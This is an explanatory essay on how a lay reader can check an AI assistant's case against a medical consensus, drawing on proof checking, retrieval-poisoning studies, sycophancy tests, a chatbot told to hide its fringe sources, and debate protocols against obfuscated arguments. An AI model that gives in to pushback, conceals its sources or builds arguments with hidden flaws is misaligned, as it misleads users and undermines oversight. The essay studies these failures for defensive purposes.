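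Dong and colleagues give the best indication of how much an unsuccessful check counts against a paper, because they followed up with the authors. They used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, the agent judged that 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, for example because they had already explained that the data were private or that the full experiment took too long. Of the 48 checks that succeeded, three still called for a clarification or repair. The conference raised 20 problems with authors and eventually closed them all, though in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

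These studies cover machine learning, and rates in medicine could be quite different. If the assistant reports a failed rerun of the evidence for D, the patient should ask what stopped it. "The file was missing" is a very different answer from "the trial's own data give more deaths than the article", which she can check in the registry. Cost may limit how far she can go. 机器之心 put the median cost of a complete ICML reproduction at about $8,900, with 17 papers costing over $100,000. Her own check of D requires little more than five trial reports and some division.

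### A disproof of what most mathematicians believed

Mathematics should be the easiest place to check an AI's dissent, because a proof contains all its evidence. Unlike a clinical study, it has no patients lost to follow-up and no rules for excluding data. In May 2026 an AI system produced a proof that contradicted what most specialists believed, and they accepted it.

The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does a little better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that if the largest possible number of pairs is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

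OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that for some fixed number δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. The original proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that it can be 0.014. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, so nobody could confirm the result by drawing points and counting pairs.

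The construction extends Erdős's grid, which can be described using numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each contains many numbers of absolute value 1, and adding one of these to a point moves it exactly one unit. With enough of them, a finite set of points contains far more unit distances than the grid does. The difficult part is proving that infinitely many suitable number systems exist, which takes theorems from algebraic number theory, a field that few geometers know well.

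OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the number theory involved and was soon convinced. He and eight others then published a shorter version that they had verified themselves, with comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). A week after the announcement, Senger, who wasn't one of the nine, treated the conjecture as disproved in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), but he cited their work and didn't present a check of his own.

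OpenAI also claimed that a general-purpose model had found the proof autonomously. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing how it was found, but it contains no evidence of how much help the model had. To judge that, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account and the abridged record of the model's reasoning that OpenAI released.

A lay reader could not have checked the proof. The short version takes only a few pages, but Victor Wang, one of its authors, estimates that it requires one or two semesters of graduate study in algebraic number theory. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the disproof in detail. Like everyone else outside the field, he relied on colleagues who had it. The second premise of the argument for tracing, that a non-expert can check each claim, fails here even though every step of the evidence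 is public.

A reader who trusted the result in May was therefore still deferring to experts. She could check that nine named mathematicians had endorsed the proof and look up what they work on. Once they had endorsed it, she no longer had to choose between the AI and the specialists.

The earlier consensus was also unusual, because mathematicians believed the conjecture but knew that nobody had proved it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks that most people who worked on this one were trying to prove it and spent little serious time looking for a counterexample. Gowers recalls that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it, partly because he believed an incorrect account of how it related to a similar problem. A guideline that rests on large trials has stronger support than the conjecture had, so the disproof is weak evidence that an AI would be right about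 D.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warned that we can't tell from this success how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

### What a proof-checking program would settle

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI system first translates the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument into a formal language. The program then tests whether each step follows logically from the basic assumptions of mathematics and results it has already checked. Anyone can rerun the check and get the same result.

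This would deal with most of Wood's worry, since a persuasive style has no effect on the program. It would help most with long proofs. Wang thought that if the argument about unit distances had been longer, the mathematicians might have been less willing to spend time on the details. A reader who knows no mathematics could run the check, though she couldn't check a proof written for people. She would have to make sure that the proof has no gaps, because Lean lets an author put a placeholder where a step is missing. The program gives a warning when this happens and can list every assumption that a theorem depends on.

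The check would not show whether the formal theorem matches the question people were asking. Suppose somebody translated "*n* points" in a way that lets several points occupy the same place. If half the points are in one place and half are in another one unit away, each point in the first group is one unit from each point in the second, which makes *n*²/4 pairs. With 100 points that is 2,500 pairs, and the number grows far faster than Erdős's conjecture allows. The program would accept this as a valid disproof of the formal statement, but it would not disprove the conjecture, which is about distinct points.

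Finding such a mistake is much easier than checking the proof, because the formal statement may be only a few lines long. But it uses terms defined elsewhere, and each has to mean what mathematicians mean by it. A lay reader could probably follow an explanation of a flaw, but to be confident that there isn't one, she would want a mathematician to read the statement.

The same problem arises with a calculation that isn't a full proof. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public package of *certificates*, which are sets of numbers that a program can use to confirm a particular value of δ. The patient could answer her first two questions by downloading and running the package. She would still need the proof to see why those numbers guarantee anything about points on a flat surface.

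For D, the hard part is translating the claim into formal terms. A program can confirm that 246 divided by 250 is 0.98, but "D does not reduce deaths" has no formal version until somebody decides which patients, deaths and trials it refers to.

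## Evidence left out and sources that are unreliable

The patient's checks so far have not tested the third premise of the argument for tracing, that the evidence in the assistant's case fairly represents the evidence as a whole. Every citation and calculation can pass those checks even if the assistant left out most of the evidence.

Suppose 200 trials compare a placebo with a drug that does nothing. Researchers usually count a trial as showing a difference if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The difference can go either way, so about five trials (2.5%) will favour the drug and about five will favour the placebo.

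200 × 0.025 = 5

About five trials will therefore make the drug look helpful, five will make it look harmful, and 190 will show no clear difference. If each trial has 500 patients per group and about 50 of them die, a favourable trial needs a result like 41 deaths on the drug and 60 on placebo. Someone who cites only the five favourable trials can report that deaths fell by about 30% in every one. The articles exist and support the claims, and rerunning the analyses gives the same numbers.

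The assistant could build a case against D in the same way, from five trials in which D looked harmful by chance. It could do this without intending to deceive, because a search for "D increases deaths" is likely to favour those trials.

### A climate paper with a chatbot as lead author

Cohler, Legates and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* that natural causes explain most of the observed warming. The paper lists Grok 3 as lead author, ahead of four people. It criticizes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research and attributes the warming to human emissions.

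The argument's first claim is that human emissions can't build up in the air, because they make up only 4% of the carbon that enters it each year and a molecule of carbon dioxide stays there for only about four years. The second is that temperature rises before carbon dioxide does, which suggests that warming releases the gas. The third is that climate models don't match the measured temperatures and that adjustments to weather station records exaggerate the warming. The fourth is that the IPCC relies on only one of 27 reconstructions of the sun's past output, and that some of the others could explain 50% to 100% of the warming.

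According to the paper's statement of contributions, Grok 3 wrote the whole manuscript, but the human co-authors "played a crucial role in steering its development". They told it that it had left out recent papers by Hermann Harde and Willie Soon, and it revised its assessment after discussing the evidence with them. They also corrected many errors in its references. Soon is one of the co-authors, and he or Harde wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 47 works in the final reference list. The statement calls the result "Grok 3's true belief at this point in time". The paper doesn't reproduce the conversation, so readers can't see what Grok 3 had concluded before its co-authors intervened.

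The journal, *Science of Climate Change*, received the paper on 6 March 2025 and accepted it 12 days later. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* quotes Debora Weber-Wulff, who studies academic integrity, as saying that serious peer review takes time. The journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the IPCC, and its publisher, the Norwegian Climate Realists, opposes mainstream climate science. Science Feedback couldn't find the journal in several scientific databases and took this as a sign that its reviewers weren't climate experts, though a missing database entry is weak evidence of that.

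The journal's aim is relevant to the third premise because five of the paper's 47 references come from that journal. The journal's obscurity and quick review don't make any of the paper's claims false.

Experts told the AFP journalist Manon Jacob that the paper cites work other scientists dispute. Grok 3 and its co-authors replied with a letter that called her article a "baseless, politically motivated attack" and demanded a retraction and an apology, according to Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*.

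### Three of its claims

One claim is that the lockdowns of 2020 cut emissions by 7% but had no visible effect on the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The paper reports that the level there rose from 414.4 parts per million in 2019 to 416.4 in 2020. It cites a real article by Corinne Le Quéré and others about daily emissions during the lockdowns, but that article appeared in July 2020, so it can't contain an average for the whole year. A lay reader could tell from the article's title and date alone that the claim fails the citation check.

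She could then look up the numbers in the public record. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration gives averages of about 411.7 for 2019 and 414.2 for 2020, so the paper's figures look more like those for 2020 and 2021. Correcting them wouldn't weaken the argument, since the level did keep rising. But nobody should have expected a visible dip. By the paper's own figures, 298 billion tonnes of carbon correspond to 140 parts per million, so the 2020 cut in emissions of 0.7 billion tonnes corresponds to about 0.3. By its estimate, the 1998 El Niño alone released seven times as much carbon as that cut.

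The 4% figure is about right, since human emissions are about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year out of a total of 230 billion. The paper then argues that the oceans absorb about 5 billion tonnes and the land about 3 billion, and that this neutralises the human contribution.

10 − 5 − 3 = 2

By these figures, 2 billion tonnes remain in the air every year. A century at that rate would add 200 billion tonnes, and the paper's figure for the entire increase since 1750 is 298 billion. The 4% is accurate, but it compares human emissions with natural emissions and leaves out what nature absorbs. The patient could catch this by subtracting, if she noticed the three numbers in the middle of a long paragraph.

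The claim that carbon dioxide stays in the air for about four years passes the checks. The paper cites a 2017 article by Harde in *Global and Planetary Change*, which exists and gives that estimate. In 2018, the same journal published a comment by Peter Köhler and colleagues, who objected that Harde had confused how long a single molecule stays in the air with how long an added amount lasts. When the ocean absorbs one molecule and releases another, the first molecule's stay is over but the total in the air hasn't changed, so an added amount can last much longer than a single molecule does.

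The 47 references don't include Köhler's comment. The paper also cites an article in which Ole Humlum and colleagues found that temperature changes come before changes in carbon dioxide, but it doesn't cite Mark Richardson's 2013 comment on that article. Richardson pointed out that the article's method removes long-term trends from the data, so it can't reveal what caused the long-term rise in carbon dioxide.

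A lay reader could find both comments by searching for each cited article's title plus the words "comment on". She might not be able to judge who is right, but she would know that the case relies on disputed articles and leaves out the dispute.

Some errors survived the co-authors' corrections. The conclusion cites Harde with the reference number of a study of Antarctic ice, and Soon with that of a US temperature dataset. These are clerical slips, since the right numbers appear elsewhere in the paper. The paper also claims that climate models, including CESM2, share half their code. The reference for this claim is harder to excuse, because it is a 2005 correction to an article about soot, and CESM2 came out in 2018.

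### When the user does the steering

Grok 3's co-authors attribute its change of position to the evidence they showed it, but chatbots also change their answers when shown no evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026.

Researchers asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed their correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, the models answered simple questions correctly about 90% of the time, but repeated disagreement lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model eventually accepted at least one false claim, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

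News outlets disagree about one of the results. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK reports that eight in ten of the switches to wrong answers came at the first mild objection. The second version fits the other figures better, because accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points if models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers.

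The experiment can't show what happened in Grok 3's conversation with its co-authors. An assistant should change its view when given good evidence, and the final text may look the same whether it did that or simply gave in. A patient who distrusts her guidelines could also unintentionally push her own assistant to argue against them. She should keep the whole conversation and compare the assistant's first answer with its last. If the conclusion changed after she objected, she can look for new evidence that explains the change.

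### Ten papers and a set of instructions

Whoever configures a chatbot can choose its sources, and the user may never know. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-5.1 and gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. One chatbot's papers were about gravitational waves, and the other's were about the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The researchers told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

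Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the altered versions mostly scored between 0 and 2. Physicists know of no deeper law that explains the fine structure constant, but the altered chatbot said that one exists and that the literature consistently supports this.

Collins and colleagues write that lay users would have no way to see the difference, but they didn't test any lay users. Their evidence is that the non-physicists among them, who had helped set up the experiment, couldn't have told the answers apart on their own.

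A careful lay reader might have noticed problems in the answer about the fine structure constant. It lists ten explanations, among them the packing of spheres, the golden ratio and knots in spacetime, as if they agreed. One of them predicts 136.85 for the inverse of the constant, but the measured value is 137.04, which anyone can look up. The answer also gives authors and years without titles or journals. A reader who insisted on full references would either get none, which is a reason to reject the case, or find that everything came from the same website.

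But the instruction to hide the sources was optional. Without it, the chatbot could have cited ten real papers and described them accurately.

### One misleading document

A research agent can also go wrong when nobody has told it what to trust. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had an AI model write documents supporting it. They placed these documents among the material that the agents could retrieve. They tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models.

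None of the reports endorsed the false conclusions without the misleading documents, but 54.7% did with one document. Adding more made little difference, and the share peaked at 61% with three. Zhu and colleagues also gave the documents directly to Google's Gemini Deep Research and left its web search on. Its reports endorsed the false conclusion 27% of the time with one document and 54% with three.

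Documents written like scientific papers misled the open-source systems 61% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Timing mattered more. A document introduced before the research began misled the agent in 40.5% of reports. That rose to 85.5% when the document was introduced just before the agent wrote its report, since the agent had less opportunity to find anything that contradicted it.

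Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each judged it misleading. Those five included all three models that powered the research agents, so a model could reject a document when asked to check it and still rely on it when writing a report.

The researchers also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, which is close to an automated version of tracing. Without any defence, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports. Claim-by-claim checking reduced this to between 20% and 58%, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to verify evidence during the research resulted in a rate of 15% with the best model and 62% with the worst. The checking agent searched the same contaminated material as the research agent, so it could find the misleading document again and count it as confirmation.

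These rates don't measure how often the patient's assistant will encounter a misleading document, because the researchers made sure there was one to find. Some of the false conclusions were also about things that don't exist, and the web may contain little that contradicts them. An assistant researching D would find many articles that contradict a misleading one. Still, if an essential claim depends on a single source, the patient should look for a second one that doesn't depend on the first.

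### How to find missing evidence

Researchers have had some success detecting omissions when they had a complete list to compare against. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what medical journals had published.

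| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them positive (94%). In the FDA's records, there were 74 trials, 38 of them positive (51%). Checking each published article could not have revealed the 23 missing trials.

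If no list exists, the results can still suggest that something is missing. In the example of the useless drug, all five cited trials only just reached the threshold. Even if the drug reduced deaths by as much as those trials reported, a trial of that size would miss the threshold about half the time, so all five would reach it only about once in 32 times. That is a reason to ask about other trials, but it doesn't prove that they exist or identify them.

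Language models have trouble noticing omissions even when given the full text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 out of 100. Newer models may well do better, but the test always provides the complete document, while the patient has only the edited version, which is the assistant's case. To find an omission, she or her software has to know from another source what a complete case would contain.

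She can find some of the omitted evidence by checking who has cited each essential article, because later authors often cite work to dispute it. She can also search the trial registry for every trial of D, including unpublished ones. Neither method will find a trial that nobody registered.

### What the remedies cost

The patient can instead ask the assistant to show how it selected its studies, starting with the databases, search terms, search date and rules for including a study. This takes the assistant almost no effort, and she can repeat the search in an evening to see whether she gets roughly the same list. But the search can still be slanted even when the assistant describes it. Searching for "D" and "harm" will miss many trials in which nobody was harmed, and the assistant may have written the rules after it saw the results. The rule excluding trials of D shorter than two years was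 clear, but it still removed three of the five trials.

A list of all eligible studies, with a reason for each exclusion, is more useful. In the example of the useless drug, the list would include the 190 trials without a clear difference, and the patient would quickly see that the case fails. But the list is also far more work to check. At five minutes per trial, 200 trials would take almost 17 hours, and the patient may not be able to assess each reason for exclusion. She could check 20 trials at random and ask a specialist only about the exclusions that change the result.

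The assistant can also give the strongest evidence against its own conclusion and explain why that evidence doesn't change it. This takes about a page, which the patient can read in minutes. But the assistant chooses the evidence, so it may pick an objection that is easy to answer. Cohler and colleagues describe the IPCC's view that the oceans take centuries to absorb the extra carbon, but leave out the objection that Harde had confused two quantities. The patient can ask a different assistant, or better, a specialist, for the strongest objection and see whether it is the one the first assistant gave.

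The models in the UNESCO experiment gave in easily, so how she asks matters too. If she tells the assistant that it must be wrong, it may abandon a sound case. It is better to ask for the contrary evidence before she has expressed an opinion.

### Experts also select

A defender of the dissenting case can reply that expert reviews also leave out evidence. Guideline committees exclude trials, and the IPCC has to choose which reconstruction of the sun's output to use. If it chose badly, a case that includes the other 26 reconstructions is correcting an omission.

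This is a fair point, and the antidepressant trials strengthen it. Any committee that relied on the journals saw only some of the trials, chosen by others, and might not have known that any were missing. A dissenting case that included the unpublished trials would have given readers a more accurate picture than the experts had.

But Cohler and colleagues also do what they complain about. They prefer the reconstructions in which the sun's output varied more, largely because these match the warming in the temperature records they trust. They are choosing evidence by its result, as in the case built from five of 200 trials. Their source for the 27 reconstructions is a report that Soon co-wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

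Expert reviews also face more opposition than a chatbot's case does. The IPCC publishes the review comments on its drafts, with the authors' replies, and its 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000 comments. Most reviewers may share the same assumptions, so this process doesn't guarantee a fair selection of evidence, but it lets critics point out what is missing.

The patient can hold both sides to the same standard by also asking the guideline committee for its search, its list of trials and its reasons for excluding others. Many committees publish these. If the assistant's list contains a large trial that the committee never considered, she has a specific question for her doctor. If the committee considered every trial on the assistant's list and many more, she has a good reason to prefer the guideline, even if she doesn't understand the medicine.

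## Whether checked claims establish the conclusion

Suppose the patient has checked the assistant's 40 claims and found them all true, and a specialist agrees that the assistant was right to leave out the trials shorter than two years. The argument for tracing still depends on its fourth premise, that the conclusion follows from the claims.

The assistant's own numbers can fail to support its conclusion. The assistant concludes that D does not reduce deaths, but the long trials left unclear whether D changes the risk of death. The interval around their risk ratio ran from 0.83 to 1.16, so D could still prevent about one death in six.

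### What connects evidence to a conclusion

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed such steps in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, someone argues that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. The argument relies on a *warrant*, the reason why the evidence supports the conclusion. Toulmin called the support for the warrant its *backing*, and the circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply *rebuttals*.

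| Part of the argument | Harry | Drug D |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Harry was born in Bermuda | As many patients died on D as on placebo |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | If D prevented deaths, a trial of this size would show fewer deaths on D |
| Backing | The nationality laws | Statistics on how often trials of this size miss a real effect |
| Rebuttal | Both his parents were foreigners | Many of the patients stopped taking D |
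| Conclusion | Harry is presumably a British subject | D presumably does not reduce deaths |

The patient could confirm every death in the trial and still be wrong about D, just as a reader could find Harry's birth certificate and still be wrong about his nationality. Toulmin's conclusion includes "presumably", which the assistant left out.

### Support for every part of a claim

Sources can match every part of a claim without supporting the whole. Suppose the assistant had written that D damaged the kidneys of patients over 70 within two years. One study found kidney damage at very high doses, a second enrolled patients over 70, and a third lasted two years. A reader who checked for the damage, the age group and the period separately would find all three, but no study showed what the claim describes.

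In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested fact-checking programs for this problem. Each program received a claim and some evidence, decided whether the evidence supported the claim, and quoted the passage it relied on. Dey and Collomosse call that passage the warrant, but Toulmin used the term for the reason the passage supports the claim. A separate AI model then tested whether the passage entailed the claim.

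The researchers ran three small open models on four sets of claims. In 10 of the 12 combinations, more than half of the "supported" verdicts failed the test. On one set, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67% of the time, but only 30% of its "supported" verdicts came with a passage that entailed the claim. The problem is probably smaller than this suggests, because the testing model rejected more than 40% of the correct "supported" verdicts on the two sets with human-checked evidence.

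Next, the programs split each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and searched for evidence on each part. This lowered accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations. It fell most for Gemma 2 9B on claims based on Wikipedia, from 88.7% to 61.1%. A fragment such as "within two years" matches many passages when it is separated from the rest of the claim.

The repair was to show the model the whole claim again and ask whether any passage supported or contradicted all of it. This recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations and raised Gemma's accuracy on the Wikipedia claims to 78.7%. Splitting the claims into ordinary short statements, without the six fixed questions, gave 93.3% on the same claims, so the rigid form seems to have caused most of the loss. A further filter caught many verdicts that combined passages about different events, but it couldn't help when a program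 had quoted a passage about the wrong person or thing.

These tests cover the step from a passage to a claim, which is simpler than the step from 40 claims to a conclusion about a drug. If fragments lead programs to errors even in the simpler step, the patient has good reason to reread each claim as a whole after checking its parts.

### Why 39 true claims out of 40 may not be enough

Some claims matter more than others because more of the argument depends on them. The sketch below shows the main part of the case against D, with an asterisk beside each essential claim.

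```
D does not reduce deaths (needs A, B and C)
|
+-- A*  The long trials show no benefit (A1 or A2 is enough)
|   +-- A1  The largest trial found as many deaths on D as on placebo
|   |   +-- R*  The largest trial recorded its deaths accurately
|   +-- A2  The long trials combined give a risk ratio of 0.98
|       +-- R*  The largest trial recorded its deaths accurately
|
+-- B*  Results in people over 70 also hold for younger adults
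|
+-- C*  The benefit in earlier trials doesn't outweigh this (C1 or C2 is enough)
    +-- C1  Kidney damage from D cancels the early benefit
    +-- C2  The largest trial deserves more weight than the earlier ones
```

The patient can find the essential claims by deleting one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. She can delete C1 and still rely on C2, but deleting R removes the support for both A1 and A2, because the largest trial supplied most of the patients in the combined analysis.

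The percentage of claims verified doesn't measure whether an argument is sound, because it gives every claim equal weight. If R is false and the other 39 claims with sources are true, the figure is 97.5%, but the conclusion has lost its support. In another case, ten false claims about the drug's price and history could lower the figure to 75% and leave the argument intact. The percentage also omits B and C2, for which the assistant gave no source.

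The structure of an argument also determines how quickly small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is 36%.

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose instead that the same claims form two independent sets of ten, and either set is enough to establish the conclusion. Each set has about a 60% chance of holding, so the chance that at least one holds is 84%.

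1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰)² ≈ 0.84

These are the chances that the argument holds up. The chance that its conclusion is true may be different, because D could be useless even if the assistant's argument is bad.

The figures also depend on the claims being independent. If all 20 were true together or false together, the chance that they all hold would be 95%. If exactly one of the 20 were false, and it was equally likely to be any of them, each claim would still be 95% likely to be true, but the chance that they all hold would be zero.

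### Five papers, one dataset

A1 and A2 mostly count the same deaths, so they aren't two separate findings. Separate papers can overlap in the same way. Suppose five papers report that D harms the kidneys, and each report is three times as likely if D harms them as if it doesn't. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds of harm by 243.

3⁵ = 243

If all five papers used the records of one hospital, an error in those records would affect them all. The later papers would still add some evidence, because they show that different researchers got the same answer from the same data. But the odds should rise by a factor much closer to 3 than to 243.

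The patient can often tell when papers share data, even without medical training. Papers about the same trial usually give the same registration number, and papers that list the same hospital, dates and number of patients probably share their data. She should check the experts' guidelines the same way, since ten guidelines that rely on the same three trials aren't ten independent confirmations.

### Weighing the case against the evidence for the consensus

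An argument can consist of true claims and still be weaker than the argument on the other side. Suppose the patient starts with even odds on whether D works. The evidence behind the guidelines is 40 times as likely if D works as if it doesn't. The assistant's evidence is 10 times as likely if D doesn't work as if it does. The odds that D doesn't work are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

1/1 × 1/40 × 10/1 = 1/4

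On the guidelines' evidence alone, the odds were 1 to 40, or about 2%. The assistant has given her a real reason for doubt, but D probably still works.

This calculation treats the two bodies of evidence as separate. If the guideline committees considered the largest trial, the factor of 40 already includes its effect, and multiplying by 10 counts it twice. The patient can check whether the guidelines cite the trial or are older than it. She can't easily work out the factors, because that requires judging how good each study is.

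She might hope that an AI system could do the weighing for her. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems combine papers into a verdict. It used 718 claims from five databases that experts maintain, on subjects such as proteins, atomic nuclei and planets around other stars. The systems had to decide whether the literature supported or refuted each claim, but could decline to answer.

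For 406 of the biology claims, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract from an expert reference. Its verdicts matched the databases 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% when it was given five abstracts from an ordinary search. In both tests, the model too often treated a lack of support as a refutation. The assistant made a similar mistake when it concluded from an unclear result that D does not reduce deaths.

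ProClaim, the system that Ai and colleagues built, did better. It searches repeatedly and keeps a list of facts, each linked to its paper and marked as for, against or neutral. It matched the databases about 80% of the time on those biology claims and 73% of the time overall, compared with 68% for the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex. The list itself seems to have helped. On a sample of 200 claims, the researchers gave Sonnet the same papers in different forms, and Sonnet matched the databases 77% of the time with the listed facts, 70% with full texts and 65% with abstracts. This supports tracing somewhat, because a list of claims tied to sources was a better basis for a verdict than the papers themselves.

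The scores can't show whether an AI system is good at correcting experts. The databases record what experts accept, so a system that correctly identified an expert error would lose a point. For one database, Ai and colleagues labelled a claim as supported if at least five papers agreed on it, but those papers may not have used separate data.

Medical conclusions appear to be harder. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a comparison between AI conclusions and Cochrane reviews, which carefully summarize the research on a medical question. The best system scored 0.337 out of 1 for accuracy and coverage combined when it couldn't look up the review. Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence could look it up, but 51% to 59% of their conclusions contradicted the review at least once. Cochrane reviews can be wrong, but these tools are unlikely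 to have corrected the experts in half of all cases.

### A false step that nobody can find

A long argument can be wrong even if nobody can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020). In debates on physics questions before human judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was false, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

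One of Barnes and Christiano's examples concerns prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime without revealing its divisors. Someone who wants to argue that it is prime can divide the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Barnes and Christiano use two ranges, but suppose there are 1,000. If the number is the product of two primes, at most two of the 1,000 claims are false. A reader who could somehow check 50 ranges at random would miss the false claims at least 90% of the time, and she would then report that every claim she had checked was true.

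In another example, every step is almost certainly true, but the argument is certain to fail. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of formal logic. So exactly one of the two is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can then split each claim in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true, but they cannot all be true.

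The method is looser on ordinary subjects. The debater chooses a related claim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, argues that it implies the conclusion, and then repeats this. An assistant that searches for plausible steps towards a conclusion could produce such an argument without intending to deceive.

The patient can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be just as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano give an honest physics argument that had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) offers one explanation, which is that reasoning short enough for an AI system to check may become far too long when somebody breaks it into steps a person can judge.

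Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right despite a few flaws. The case against D may be short enough, at 40 claims and a handful of inferences, but it isn't robust, since it fails if R is false. It is uncertain how often the problem occurs in practice, because Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

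### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller ones. Another, the *estimator*, states how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The two repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains points when it is right about the estimator's errors and loses points when it is wrong.

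A simplified one-round version shows why this helps. Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 90%. The prover picks one and says 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if the claim is false, so on average it gains nothing.

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If the prover knew that all ten claims were true, it would gain 0.1 points every time. An honest prover can therefore gain points from the estimator's doubts, but not a prover that has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

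An honest prover can win only if it can answer every smaller question that its argument raises. The argument also has to be *stable*, which means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Here ρ should be small, and the bound must hold however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. The majority disappears only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong. If exactly ten of them, chosen at random, were wrong, each would have a 25% chance of error and the majority would disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 60 of its claims to be true has a ρ of 60, because if exactly one claim, chosen at random, were false, each would have only a 1 in 60 chance of error but the argument would still fail.

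The estimator can defeat an unstable argument even if it is true, because the debate provides no way to tell it from a false one. This is cautious, but it excludes arguments that depend on every detail, as mathematical proofs do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling those with proofs that a program such as Lean can check.

Their guarantee applies to training. A prover trained under these rules does best over many questions by answering correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that any single debate reaches the right answer. The theory assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. The main theorem in an earlier version contained an error because of how that version defined stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed it.

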